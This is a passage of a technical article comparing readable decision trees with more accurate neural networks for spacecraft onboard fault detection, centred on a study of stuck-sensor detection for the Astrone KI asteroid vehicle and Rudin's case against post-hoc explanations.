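# Interpretability versus accuracy in choosing a fault detector for spacecraft and other safety-critical onboard systems

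## Onboard fault detection and the models used for it

Fault detection, isolation and recovery (FDIR) is the set of onboard functions that detect a fault in a spacecraft, locate it and respond to it. Conventional FDIR compares individual measurements with fixed limits. Researchers have also trained machine-learning models that detect some faults fixed limits miss. These models differ in how easily an engineer can understand how they work. A small decision tree is a set of yes-or-no tests that fits on a page. A neural network is often more accurate, but its output is calculated from many numerical weights, and an engineer can learn very little by reading them.

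Engineers disagree about which kind of fault detector to fly. Some want a detector whose rules they can read. Others would accept an opaque neural network if conventional software, called a safety cage, checks its outputs and limits their effects. A third group would keep the network and add a separate method to explain its alarms.

### Why a spacecraft has to find its own faults

In November 2026, Voyager 1 reached a distance of one light-day from Earth, about 25.9 billion kilometers. It had just stopped sending science and engineering data, which the mission team noticed on November 14, according to NASA's *Voyager 1 Engineers Analyze Data Issue, Ready to Confirm Light-day* (2026). Its radio carrier signal still arrived but contained no data. In *Light-day journey*, Foust (2026) quotes project manager Suzanne Dodd on how the distance slows repairs: "It takes two days to diagnose anything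 with a spacecraft."

Voyager is an extreme case, but much closer spacecraft also spend long periods out of contact. The Parker Solar Probe cannot reach the ground during many of its passes near the Sun, so it has to protect itself (Jones, Fretz and colleagues, 2019, *Integrating Reliability Engineering with Fault Management to Create Resilient Space Systems*). The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS) writes the engineering standards for European missions. Its current operability standard (ECSS, 2025) typically requires a deep-space mission to continue normal operations without ground contact for ten days plus the longest solar conjunction, the period when the Sun stands between the spacecraft and Earth. For missions nearer Earth, designers have to allow for expected ground station coverage and the longest unplanned outage on the ground.

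An anomaly can disable a system within seconds (Stottler and Finnigan, 2025, *Modular AI for Faults*), so some faults would do their damage before a ground controller could respond, even with a live link. The ground also has less data, because the radio link can carry only part of the telemetry, the stream of measurements a spacecraft records about itself. ECSS requires that onboard functions have access to all of the engineering telemetry.

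### One fault through the monitoring chain

Many European spacecraft run their FDIR through the Packet Utilization Standard (PUS), which ECSS (2016) defines as a set of numbered services. *Convolutional neural network design and evaluation* (Gallon, Schiemenz et al., 2025) describes how projects link these services into a chain. For example, suppose that a gyroscope, which measures how fast the spacecraft rotates, normally reads between −2 and 2 degrees per second, and that engineers have set its limits at −3 and 3. Its electronics then fail and the reading jumps to 8.

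Service 12, onboard monitoring, detects this. Its parameter monitors can check whether a value is inside a range (a limit check), whether a status word matches its expected value (an expected-value check) or, optionally, whether the change between consecutive values is inside a range (a delta check). A monitor can also have a validity condition, which prevents false alarms from, for example, a gyroscope that is switched off. Here the limit check fails because the value, 8, is above the limit of 3.

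A single sample over a limit does not trigger a response, because noise or a corrupted reading can cause it, and ECSS forbids FDIR to trigger on a single sample of a parameter. The chain therefore waits for a set number of consecutive abnormal samples, called the persistency. With ten samples a second and a persistency of five, the gyroscope readings must stay abnormal for about half a second, and one normal reading restarts the count. A longer persistency suppresses more false alarms but delays the response to real faults.

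A functional monitor then combines the results of one or more parameter monitors. It works as a logical OR if it needs only one of them to fail, and as an AND if it needs all of them to fail. Gallon and colleagues place the persistency count at this stage, whereas the PUS standard puts a "repetition number" inside each parameter check. The effect is the same for a fault in a single parameter.

Once the functional monitor fails, Service 5 reports an event whose identifier usually indicates the cause of the fault. Service 19 looks up the recovery action for that event, and Service 18 or 21 runs it as a stored procedure or command sequence. Here, the action might be to switch off the gyroscope and start its backup. Operators can extend this chain in flight. In one European Space Agency (ESA) procedure, a single command can add as many as 13 parameters to the monitoring list and link each to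 a check and its event reports.

ECSS requires FDIR to handle a failure at the lowest possible level and pass it to the next level only if the lower one cannot resolve it. Projects commonly use five levels. First, the unit tries to correct itself. If it cannot, the central software reconfigures the subsystem or switches to a spare unit. At the third level, a software alarm restarts the onboard computer or switches to its backup. At the fourth, a hardware alarm does the same without relying on the software. If all of these fail, ground controllers intervene.

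At the upper levels, the spacecraft may enter safe mode, a minimal, protected state in which it suspends its mission and waits for the ground. ECSS reserves safe mode for faults that affect a critical function of the whole system, and only the ground can start the return to normal operations. An unnecessary entry therefore wastes observing time or interrupts service, which is why NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) counts it as a harm to mission performance. JPL also notes that designers have traditionally built FDIR to tolerate only one fault at a time.

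Learned detectors join a system in which an engineer can already read every step of this chain. Under the ECSS rules, the spacecraft must be able to report each monitor's complete definition, including its thresholds and filters, and operators on the ground must be able to change those thresholds by command.

### What fixed limits miss

Suppose the same gyroscope's output freezes at 0.7 degrees per second. This is a stuck value, a sensor fault in which the output stops changing, often inside its normal range. The limit check passes every sample because 0.7 is a normal reading.

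The delta check does not help much either. A healthy rotation rate rises and falls, so the permitted range of changes has to include zero, and a frozen signal changes by exactly zero. A project can write a special monitor for stale data, which Kolcio (2024) lists among the conventional kinds, but it may miss a frozen gyroscope if measurement noise continues on top of the frozen value, because the samples are then never quite identical. It may also flag a healthy gyroscope, which gives a flat signal when the spacecraft flies straight. Gallon and colleagues use this second case to argue for looking at two sensors together, because on a straight flight over an asteroid the gyroscope is flat but the accelerometer reading still varies with local gravity.

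PUS monitoring handles comparisons between measurements badly, because a functional monitor combines only the pass-or-fail results of separate checks. To compare the measurements themselves, someone has to program a new parameter. In practice, the conventional chain detects a stuck value through its consequences. The attitude controller keeps correcting for a rotation of 0.7 degrees per second that may no longer exist, the spacecraft turns away from its target, and some other parameter eventually leaves its range. A higher level of FDIR then reacts, but by then the fault has spread beyond the sensor.

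Model-based fault detection is an alternative to machine learning. It compares telemetry with an engineering model's predictions and treats a deviation as a possible fault. Kolcio contrasts this with conventional monitors, each of which targets a specific fault condition. For the frozen gyroscope, the model would calculate the rotation that the commanded torques should produce, and the gyroscope's reading would not match it. Engineers can inspect such a model because they wrote its equations. The drawbacks are that they have to write those equations and that the method assumes the modeled behavior is correct.

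Design models can also show where monitoring is needed before launch. NASA's *Integrating Model-Based Systems Engineering and Fault Management to Enable Autonomous Space Missions* describes how the contractor Qualtech Systems converted a design model for HelioSwarm, a planned NASA mission of nine satellites, into a fault model and generated failure-effects analyses and fault trees from it. The analysis produced recommendations on where to place sensors. This helps with the design of fault management, but a project would still need a detector to run on board.

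### From a window of telemetry to an alarm

A learned detector usually works on a window, the most recent samples from one or more sensors. Each new sample replaces the oldest. The history matters because a single sample cannot show that a signal has frozen.

**A decision tree** classifies the window by a sequence of yes-or-no tests. Engineers normally begin by reducing the window to a few features, such as the average of a signal or its spread (standard deviation). A tree for the frozen gyroscope could consist of two tests:

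- Is the spread of the gyroscope reading over the last 30 samples below 0.001 degrees per second? If not, there is no fault.
- If so, is the spread of the accelerometer reading over the same samples above 0.01 meters per second squared? If it is, raise an alarm.

The training algorithm finds the features and thresholds from labeled examples. At each branch it tries many possible tests and keeps the one that best separates faulty windows from normal ones. A common measure of how mixed a group is is the Gini impurity, 1 − p² − (1 − p)², where p is the share of faulty windows in the group. It is 0 when all windows are of one kind and 0.5 when the two kinds are equally common. An engineer can check the finished tree against knowledge of the hardware and trace any alarm to the tests that led to it. This works only while the tree is shallow, because three layers of tests give at most 8 end points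 but fifteen give up to 32,768.

**A gradient-boosted ensemble** uses many small trees and adds up their outputs. Training starts from a constant score and fits each new tree to the errors that remain. After M trees the score of a window x is

F(x) = F₀ + η × [h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + h_M(x)]

where F₀ is the starting score, h₁(x) is the number that the first tree assigns to the window, and η is a small factor that limits the influence of each tree. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−F)) converts the score into a probability of a fault, and the detector raises an alarm when the probability passes a chosen threshold.

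Each of these trees is as easy to read as the two-test example, but the ensemble is hard to read. With 300 trees of four layers, one window passes through 1,200 tests, and the alarm depends on the sum of 300 numbers, so no single path explains it. A random forest, which averages many trees trained separately, is hard to read for much the same reason. Reading one tree from the original ensemble doesn't help much, because the 200th tree, for example, only corrects the errors left by the previous 199.

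**A convolutional neural network (CNN)** can take raw samples as input instead of hand-made summaries. It slides small filters along the window. At each position, a filter multiplies the samples under it by its weights and adds the results. A filter five samples wide that covers six signals has 30 weights, plus a constant. A filter with weights −1 and 1 on consecutive samples would compute the change in a signal, so its output would stay at zero while the signal was frozen. However, training adjusts the weights to reduce classification errors, and the resulting filters need not be ones a person would recognize. Further layers combine the filter outputs, and the last layer produces a fault score.

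Gallon and colleagues designed a CNN for Astrone KI, a drone-like spacecraft for exploring asteroids. The CNN processes accelerometer and gyroscope data in separate branches, joins the branches, and gives a fault-or-no-fault output for each sensor. The PUS chain can then treat each output like any other parameter, with an expected value of zero, and apply persistency to it.

**An autoencoder** is a neural network trained to reproduce normal data. It compresses a window of telemetry into a smaller set of numbers and rebuilds the window from them. The detector raises an alarm when the reconstruction error, for example the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt samples, exceeds a threshold. Networks that predict the next stretch of telemetry work similarly, but use the prediction error instead.

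An autoencoder needs no examples of faults, which helps when a spacecraft has had few of them. An engineer can plot the original signal against the reconstructed one and see where they differ, although the network itself remains opaque. A large reconstruction error means that the telemetry is unusual, but someone still has to work out which fault, if any, caused it. Stuck values may be hard for an autoencoder to detect, because a flat line is easy to reproduce.

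### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

An interpretable model has a decision process that a person can follow. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. Narayan and Martin make a similar distinction in *Evaluating the Reliability of Explainable Machine Learning for Spacecraft Actuator Fault Detection*. They consider a linear classifier interpretable because its weights directly show what each input contributes, while a neural network needs an explanation algorithm.

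Determinism and modularity are easy to confuse with interpretability. A trained neural network with fixed weights normally gives the same output for the same input, just as a decision tree does, so determinism does not separate the two, although Gallon and colleagues contrast "fully deterministic" decision trees with black-box neural networks. They also say that the CNN's branched structure aids interpretability, because an engineer who finds poor results on one sensor knows which branch to adjust. This helps the designer but does not tell an operator why the network raised a particular alarm.

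A decision tree is interpretable only if its input features are. If each feature is an obscure mixture of forty signals, even a short rule can be hard to understand.

Explanation methods use a model's inputs and outputs rather than its internal workings. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) records the model's output for many slightly altered copies of an input, then fits a simple linear model to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) estimates each feature's contribution by comparing the model's output with and without that feature, across many combinations of the others. Both return a list of features with weights.

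A list of the measurements behind an alarm can be wrong. Narayan and Martin simulated faults in thrusters and reaction wheels (spinning wheels that turn a spacecraft), trained random forests to detect them, and used LIME and SHAP to rank the measurements behind each correct alarm. Because they had injected the faults, they knew which measurements should rank highest. In a rendezvous maneuver with fixed starting conditions, SHAP placed at least one of those measurements in its top three 82% of the time, and LIME 73%. When the starting conditions varied, the figures fell to 64% and 60%.

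The test compares explanations with the true fault, not with how the forest reached its output, so some of these failures may be faithful explanations of a forest that relied on the wrong measurements. An operator who sees only the list cannot tell whether the explanation is wrong or the forest used the wrong measurements. A shallow tree avoids this problem because the operator can read the branching rules that produce its output.

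### How to score a detector

Precision is the share of alarms that correspond to real faults, and recall is the share of real faults that the detector finds. Write TP for true positives (correct alarms), FP for false positives (false alarms) and FN for false negatives (missed faults). Then

Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Neither formula counts the normal samples that the detector correctly does not flag. Because faults are rare, a detector that never raised an alarm would still classify almost every sample correctly.

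The F-beta score combines the two measures:

F_β = (1 + β²) × Precision × Recall / (β² × Precision + Recall)

With β = 1 they count equally, and the result is the familiar F1 score. A β above 1 favors recall, and a β below 1 favors precision. The weighting is easier to see in terms of counts, where the same score equals

(1 + β²) × TP / [(1 + β²) × TP + β² × FN + FP]

A missed fault counts β² times as much as a false alarm. That is four times as much at β = 2 and a quarter as much at β = 0.5.

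All of these numbers depend on whether one scores by sample or by event. Scoring by sample treats every sample as a separate case. Scoring by event counts a fault as found if the detector flags any part of it, and counts each separate run of flags outside a fault as one false alarm. Suppose a stretch of telemetry contains four faults, one lasting 100 samples and three lasting 10 each, for a total of 130 faulty samples. Detector A flags all of the long fault, none of the short ones, and one unbroken run of 20 normal samples. Detector B detects all four faults, but late, flagging the last 40 samples of the long fault and the last 5 of each short one. It also flags five isolated normal samples.

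| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision by sample | 100/120 = 83% | 55/60 = 92% |
| Recall by sample | 100/130 = 77% | 55/130 = 42% |
| F1 by sample | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Precision by event | 1/2 = 50% | 4/9 = 44% |
| Recall by event | 1/4 = 25% | 4/4 = 100% |
| F1 by event | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| F1 by event, with a persistency of three | 0.33 | 1.00 |

Detector A is clearly better when scored by sample, because one long fault supplies most of the faulty samples, but detector B is better when scored by event. Requiring an alarm to persist for three samples removes all of B's false alarms without losing any detected faults. It doesn't remove A's false alarm, which lasts 20 samples. The scores also depend on β. Without the persistency requirement, B scores 0.80 by event with β = 2 and only 0.50 with β = 0.5.

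For a detector that triggers recovery actions, the event is usually a more relevant unit than the sample, since the spacecraft switches to its backup gyroscope once per alarm, however many samples the alarm covers. Gallon and colleagues count the recovery actions themselves, so a false positive is a false alarm that outlasts the persistency and triggers an unnecessary action. Their scoring is generous in excluding real faults that the network flags too briefly to satisfy the persistency, because the spacecraft takes no action and an operator would call those faults missed. Event scores also hide delay, since a fault found in its last few samples counts the same as one found at once, so Gallon and colleagues report delays separately.

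## A decision tree and a neural network compared on one spacecraft's sensors

In *Machine Learning-based vs Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024), Gallon, Schiemenz and colleagues at Airbus and Delft University of Technology trained a decision tree and a convolutional neural network (CNN) to detect stuck values in the sensors of Astrone KI, the asteroid vehicle for which they designed the CNN. The CNN had a recall of 96% on both sensors, while the tree had 75% on one and 68% on the other. False alarms made up a similarly small share of each model's alarms. The researchers still thought the tree was more likely to be used in flight.

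### The vehicle and the faults

Astrone KI is a concept study, so all of the data came from a simulator. Airbus developed the concept with the universities of Stuttgart and Dresden and the company Astos Solutions. The project aimed to use AI to improve the performance and reliability of an existing design for autonomous guidance, navigation and control, according to *Verbundvorhaben*, TU Dresden's final report on its share of the work.

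The comparison covers an accelerometer and an inertial measurement unit (inertial unit for short). The accelerometer measures acceleration along three axes, and the inertial unit measures rotation rate about three axes, like the gyroscope in the earlier examples.

The team analyzed how these sensors could fail and chose to target stuck values because fixed limits detect them poorly. The conventional monitoring chain would keep running as a fallback for faults the learned detector missed, although recovering later might require more drastic action.

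Each simulated fault combined three choices:

- The output freezes at its last value, or it jumps to a random value and freezes there.
- The fault affects one axis, picked at random, or all three.
- Measurement noise continues on top of the frozen value, or it stops.

The choice of whether to include noise mattered most. Without noise, the computer receives exactly the same number repeatedly, which the paper associates with a dead interface. Adding noise makes the readings scatter around the frozen value, as they might if the sensing element had jammed while the electronics behind it still worked.

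The simulator flew the vehicle from random starting conditions and inserted faults at random. The 2024 study does not report how long the faults lasted. In their 2025 follow-up, Gallon and colleagues used the same simulator to develop the CNN alone and injected faults lasting 30 to 110 samples, or 3 to 11 seconds at ten samples a second. They set the upper limit to fit many faults into the simulations, but a real sensor could stay frozen for much longer.

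### A tree built to follow three rules

The authors began with the way a person would recognize a stuck value on a plot. Much of this depends on the signal's derivative, its rate of change, which they computed from consecutive samples. They wrote down three conditions:

| Condition | Fault it indicates |
|---|---|
| The value is far outside its normal range | Frozen at a random value |
| The derivative has a spike | Frozen at a random value |
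| The derivative is zero | Frozen at a random value or at the last value |

Suppose a rotation rate normally stays between −2 and 2 degrees per second. If the reading jumps from 0.7 to 5 and freezes, all three conditions apply, because the jump produces a spike, the new value is out of range, and the derivative then stays at zero. If the reading freezes at 0.7, only the zero derivative indicates the fault.

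To turn these conditions into a detector, the authors used XGBoost, a software library for gradient-boosted trees. They allowed one tree with a maximum depth of 6 and intended it to learn tests on the value and the derivative that matched the three conditions. Training then only had to supply the numbers, such as how close to zero a derivative must be to count as zero. The authors examined the trained tree and reported that it followed their rules, but they left it out of the paper to save space, so readers can't check this. A tree of depth 6 can have up to 63 tests and 64 end points, far more than three rules need.

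It is also unclear whether the model was a single tree. The authors define their "trees number" of 1 as the number trained at each step of boosting, and they do not say how many steps they ran. According to the XGBoost documentation, the final model contains the number of trees per round multiplied by the number of rounds, unless training stops early. One tree per round for 100 rounds would produce 100 trees, which nobody could read as three rules. The authors refer to "the computed tree", which suggests that they ran one round. The two settings they report, a depth of 6 and one tree per round, are XGBoost's defaults, so they do not settle the question.

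If the detector was a single tree, it was close to conventional monitoring. Its out-of-range test is a limit check, and its spike test is a delta check. Only its test for a zero derivative does something an ordinary delta check can't. An engineer could have chosen all three thresholds by hand. The study didn't compare the tree with a hand-set version, so it is unclear how much the training added.

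### The neural network

The CNN received a window of 180 samples from both sensors, which is 18 seconds at the simulator's sampling rate in the follow-up, and classified only the last sample. It first applied two stages of convolution, each followed by max pooling, which shortens the series by keeping only the largest value in each small group of filter outputs. It then joined the results and applied one more stage of convolution and pooling.

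Recurrent networks, which process samples in order and carry a memory from one to the next, are a more common choice for time series. The researchers preferred a CNN for two reasons. A stuck value appears as a flat stretch within a window, and convolution is good at finding such shapes. A CNN also needs fewer parameters and can run more calculations in parallel, which matters on a spacecraft's limited computers.

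Both models gave a simple fault-or-no-fault answer for a sensor. They didn't have to identify the axis or the type of stuck value, because the recovery action would be the same. The authors also trained both models with the same measure of error, binary cross-entropy. For a sample with label y (1 if faulty, 0 if normal) and predicted fault probability p, it is

L = −[y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

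If a model gives a faulty sample a fault probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11, and if it gives 0.1, the loss is 2.30. A normal sample given a fault probability of 0.9 also has a loss of 2.30, so training penalized neither model more for a false alarm than for an equally confident missed fault.

The CNN's filters, learning rate and window length were tuned for the best classification scores, but the tree's settings were chosen to keep it readable. This is reasonable if the aim is to compare a readable model with a strong one, but it means that 0.75 may not be the best recall a readable tree can reach.

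### The results

| Sensor | Model | Precision | Recall | F1 (calculated from the other two) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inertial unit | Tree | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Inertial unit | CNN | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Accelerometer | Tree | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Accelerometer | CNN | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The two models' scores differ almost entirely in recall. Of every 1,000 faulty samples from the inertial unit, the tree missed 250 and the CNN missed 40. For the accelerometer, the tree missed 320 and the CNN missed 40. These scores are presumably based on individual samples, since the CNN labels one sample at a time and the authors left measures suited to real-time use for later work. They do not measure how many whole faults each model would have missed, or how quickly it would have detected the others.

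The accelerometer figures compare the two models on unequal terms. The tree was trained only on the inertial unit, whose signal is less noisy, and was then applied unchanged to the accelerometer to test whether its rules would carry over. The CNN was trained on both sensors and could use data from both when classifying either one. A tree trained on accelerometer data might have scored higher than 0.68.

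The researchers took the transfer as a sign that the tree generalizes. On frozen values without noise, it did about as well on the accelerometer as on the sensor it was trained on. That makes sense, because a dead interface gives a derivative of exactly zero on any sensor. The CNN was trained on data from both sensors, so it had no matching test, and the study can't show which model transfers better.

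The high precision figures depend on the study's balance of normal and faulty data, whereas a real sensor may work for years without freezing. Suppose the test data for the inertial unit contained 1,000 faulty and 1,000 normal samples. A precision of 0.98 would then mean that the tree raised about 15 false alarms on the normal samples, a rate of 1.5%. The CNN would have raised about 30, or 3%. If only one sample in 10,000 were faulty, each model would raise more than 100 false alarms for every faulty sample at these rates, and precision would fall below 1% for both. Persistency would remove many of these alarms if they were brief and scattered, but the study did not test the models with it.

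### How noise hides a frozen signal

Every fault the tree missed on the accelerometer was a stuck value with noise. The noise kept the derivative fluctuating, so the tree no longer treated it as zero.

A short series of invented readings shows how this happens. Suppose that the tree has learned to treat a signal as frozen when it changes by less than 0.005 degrees per second from one sample to the next. (At a fixed sampling rate, this change is proportional to the derivative.)

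| Signal | Six consecutive readings | Size of each change |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen, no noise | 0.700, 0.700, 0.700, 0.700, 0.700, 0.700 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Frozen, weak noise | 0.701, 0.699, 0.702, 0.700, 0.698, 0.701 | 0.002, 0.003, 0.002, 0.002, 0.003 |
| Frozen, strong noise | 0.71, 0.68, 0.72, 0.69, 0.71, 0.69 | 0.03, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02, 0.02 |
| Healthy, turning faster | 0.70, 0.72, 0.75, 0.77, 0.80, 0.82 | 0.02, 0.03, 0.02, 0.03, 0.02 |

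The tree detects the frozen signal when there is no noise or weak noise. With strong noise, every change is at least four times the threshold, so the tree misses the fault. Raising the threshold to 0.045 would catch it, but would also flag every sample of the healthy signal.

Taking differences makes the problem worse. If the noise in each reading is independent and has a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two readings has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, or about 1.4σ. For σ = 0.02 and normally distributed noise, only about one change in seven would fall below 0.005 by chance. Requiring a persistency of even a few samples would usually filter out these scattered detections.

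Even in a noisy signal, the tree can catch a value stuck far outside the normal range. If the signal jumps to a random value inside the range and freezes there, the spike may reveal the fault for a sample or so, but after that the tree has only the derivative. A noisy signal frozen at its last value has neither a spike nor an abnormal value. According to the paper, the tree's recall was lower on the accelerometer because it is the noisier sensor.

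They call this a systematic error that changing the algorithm alone cannot remove. Changing its inputs might help. In the table, the noisy frozen signal's average moves by only 0.007 between the first three readings and the last three, while the healthy signal's moves by 0.073. A tree could separate the two with one readable test on the difference between these averages. The authors acknowledge that features chosen by a developer can keep a model from performing as well as it could, and that may have happened here.

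The CNN's window lets it make this kind of comparison over many samples, but the scores don't show whether it does. It also had trouble with noise. Most of the faults it missed were stuck values with noise, though it detected others of this type. Some of these faults would be difficult for any detector that looked at only one sensor. On a straight flight, for example, only the CNN could check a flat rotation rate against the accelerometer.

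The paper suggests that the CNN improves on the tree "while reasoning similarly", because both have difficulty with the same faults. This is weak evidence of similar reasoning. Noise makes a frozen signal look more like a healthy one, so two detectors that worked quite differently could easily fail on the same cases.

### Which model the authors would fly

Gallon and colleagues judge an interpretable model to be more dependable than a neural network for onboard FDIR, and therefore more likely to fly. They did not measure dependability, and neither model has flown on Astrone KI.

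The noise result gives the judgement some support. The authors could identify the faults each model missed by comparing its output with the injected faults. They could also trace the tree's misses to the derivative crossing a known threshold. A project that flew this tree could list in advance the frozen signals the tree would miss and leave them to the conventional chain. The authors had no comparable explanation for the CNN's misses, and they say its opacity prevents any such consideration of its limits.

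They also warn that a neural network may need retraining after even a slight shift in the data, though they did not test this. The tree is also vulnerable to such shifts. Its recall was 0.75 on the inertial unit and 0.68 on the noisier accelerometer, so it would probably miss more faults if a sensor grew noisier with age. The tree's advantage is that an engineer would know which threshold to check.

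The study did not test a large boosted ensemble, with hundreds of trees and summaries of the same 180 samples as inputs. If such an ensemble had matched the CNN, the tree's low recall would have come from its small size and simple inputs, not from a general weakness of trees on this task. The ensemble would not have been readable, but it would have shown whether the project needed a neural network. The CNN had a longer history, a second sensor, tuned settings and a more flexible form, and the study does not show how much each of these advantages contributed.

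The authors do not recommend the tree for every spacecraft. They write that one project may put interpretability ahead of performance, while another may need to maximize a measure that their study did not include. On Astrone KI, the conventional chain might still catch the faults that the tree missed. A recall of 0.75 would be harder to accept on a spacecraft where a frozen sensor could do serious damage before anything else went out of range.

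## The case for a detector whose rules can be read

Gallon and colleagues judged their tree more dependable than a CNN that found more faults. Whether this judgment makes sense depends on what "dependable" means. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines dependability as the ability to deliver a service that users can justifiably trust. By its criterion, a system is dependable if its failures are no more frequent or severe than is acceptable.

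The CNN might do better on that criterion. The case for the tree rests on the word "justifiably". A project has to choose its detector before flight, when it has few real faults to count, so it needs other grounds for trust. Avižienis and colleagues say it can get them by finding and removing faults in the design and by forecasting which faults remain and what those could cause. A readable tree could help with both activities and with maintainability, the ability to undergo modifications and repairs, which they also count as an attribute of dependability.

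### From readable rules to justified trust

Gallon and colleagues give two reasons for using a tree with readable rules. Engineers can compare the rules with the known ways a sensor fails, and they can state the tree's blind spots before flight. By the same reasoning, they could also trace each branch to a requirement, diagnose alarms from the ground and correct thresholds in flight.

A small tree is enough to test these claims. It adds a limit check to the earlier two-test example for a frozen gyroscope:

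1. Is the spread of the gyroscope reading over the last 30 samples below 0.001 degrees per second? If so, go to test 2. If not, go to test 3.
2. Is the spread of the accelerometer reading over the same samples above 0.01 meters per second squared? If so, raise an alarm. If not, go to test 3.
3. Is the latest gyroscope reading outside the range −3 to 3 degrees per second? If so, raise an alarm. If not, there is no fault.

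Project engineers analyze how each sensor can fail, and they can compare the tree with the resulting list. Tests 1 and 2 cover a frozen output, and test 3 covers an electronics failure that makes the reading jump to 8. The tree probably misses any failure mode that has no matching branch. If a branch doesn't correspond to anything on the list, it may come from a quirk of the simulator.

This comparison can expose mistakes. Test 2 uses varying accelerometer readings as a sign that the gyroscope readings should vary too. That fails on the straight flight over an asteroid described earlier, where the tree could classify a healthy but very quiet gyroscope as frozen. An engineer who knew the mission might notice this and replace test 2 with a check on whether the attitude controller has commanded a turn.

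Other mistakes are harder to see. A threshold of 0.003 would look as plausible as 0.001, and only data can show which is right. A rule can also fit its data well and still be wrong for its purpose. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model for predicting deaths from pneumonia that rated patients with asthma as lower risk. They did die less often, because doctors treated them more aggressively, but a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn that treatment. Telemetry could mislead a tree in the same way. If operators always respond quickly to a certain warning, failures will rarely follow it in the records, and the tree may learn to ignore it.

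An engineer can also list the conditions under which the example tree will miss a fault. It misses a frozen gyroscope if noise keeps the spread above 0.001, or if the accelerometer is steady and the frozen value is within limits. Simulated faults can reveal a CNN's blind spots, but only among the cases someone thought to simulate. The tree's thresholds define exactly which readings it flags, but an engineer can't tell from them how many real faults it will miss.

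Suppose a requirement is to detect a noise-free frozen gyroscope within three seconds during a turn. At ten samples a second, 30 samples take three seconds, so the requirement traces to tests 1 and 2. Engineers can test the boundary with spreads of 0.0009 and 0.0011. A tree of depth 6 has at most 64 end points, so they can test every one. The Astrone KI network takes 180 samples of six signals, or 1,080 numbers, and has no comparable list of cases. Testing every branch confirms that the software follows the tree, but the tree may still be wrong about telemetry that nobody simulated.

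After an alarm, the spacecraft can report which end point the tree reached, which takes six bits for a tree with 64 end points. Engineers on the ground then know which conditions held and can check them against the telemetry. If they have the full window of samples, they can also rerun a CNN and reproduce its alarm, but they would still have to work out the reason for it. Even with the tree, they learn only the detector's reason for the alarm, not the physical cause. A flat reading might come from a jammed sensor, a dead interface or software that keeps copying an old value.

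If the tree raises false alarms because a healthy gyroscope is quieter than expected, operators can lower the threshold in test 1 by command, without new labeled data or retraining. They would first need to replay old telemetry through the edited tree, because training chose the tests below each branch for the windows that reached it, and a new threshold sends different windows there. A CNN has one similar setting, the fault probability at which it raises an alarm, but changing it affects every kind of fault. Correcting a single kind of error usually means retraining the network and uploading new weights.

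These are good reasons to expect a small tree to be easier to check and maintain, but there is little direct evidence that it is more dependable in operation. In *Qualitative Monitoring of the Consequences of AI Solutions in Safety-Critical Systems*, Tappe, Kelm and colleagues (2023) call decision trees "much more reliable" than opaque learned models, but they do not measure reliability. They also say that trees perform worse, by up to 40% in accuracy, though that figure comes from image recognition, not telemetry. In their work on the life-support system of Columbus, a module of the International Space Station, they use a tree-like structure to predict the consequences of recovery actions, but they accept learned models without extra supervision for detecting anomalies.

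### Rudin's argument against explaining opaque models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known general argument for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; journal version 2019). She opposes using an opaque model for an important decision and adding a post-hoc explanation. She argues partly that simple models are often just as accurate, a claim that Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, limits to problems with noisy outcomes. Her objections to post-hoc explanations do not depend on that claim.

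Her central objection is that explanations of an opaque model "must be wrong" for some inputs. An explanation that reproduced the model exactly would itself be a complete, readable model, and nobody would need the opaque one. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and the user does not know when.

Even an explanation that closely matches a model's outputs can use different inputs from the model. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so COMPAS could produce the same pattern without using race. Spacecraft signals are often correlated too. If a battery's temperature and current rise together, an explanation may name the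 temperature when the network relied on the current.

An explanation can also leave out too much. For one image classifier, a map of the regions that influenced the output looked almost the same for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". The map showed which regions the network used but not how it used them.

Rudin's strongest practical example is her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, including manhole fires and explosions. The records were messy and included typed trouble tickets and cable data from the 19th century. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Much larger gains came from reading the models, discussing them with the power engineers and correcting the data. An opaque model makes this process harder, and adding a second model to explain it gives the team two models to troubleshoot.

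This applies well to spacecraft development, where engineers can correct a simulator or a badly chosen feature before launch, but less well when an alarm occurs. Rudin writes mainly about parole, loans and medicine, where a person can read the model's reasons before acting. An onboard detector can trigger a recovery action with nobody watching. Readable rules can help engineers prevent an unnecessary switch to the backup gyroscope beforehand or understand it afterwards, but they cannot stop it as it happens.

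Rudin accepts that interpretable models take more computation and expert time to build, but considers this a smaller burden than a flawed model in a high-stakes setting. She suggests two possible rules for regulators. The stricter would ban an opaque model wherever an interpretable one performs equally well. The weaker would only require developers of an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A spacecraft team could easily adopt the weaker rule, and would then know how much accuracy, if any, it would lose by choosing a readable detector.

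### Replies from philosophy and medicine

Some philosophers deny that an inexact explanation must be misleading. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, compares post-hoc explanations to idealized scientific models, which are deliberately inaccurate but still help people understand their subject. The ideal gas law, for example, ignores the size of molecules. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, likewise points out that science has never required its models to be strictly true.

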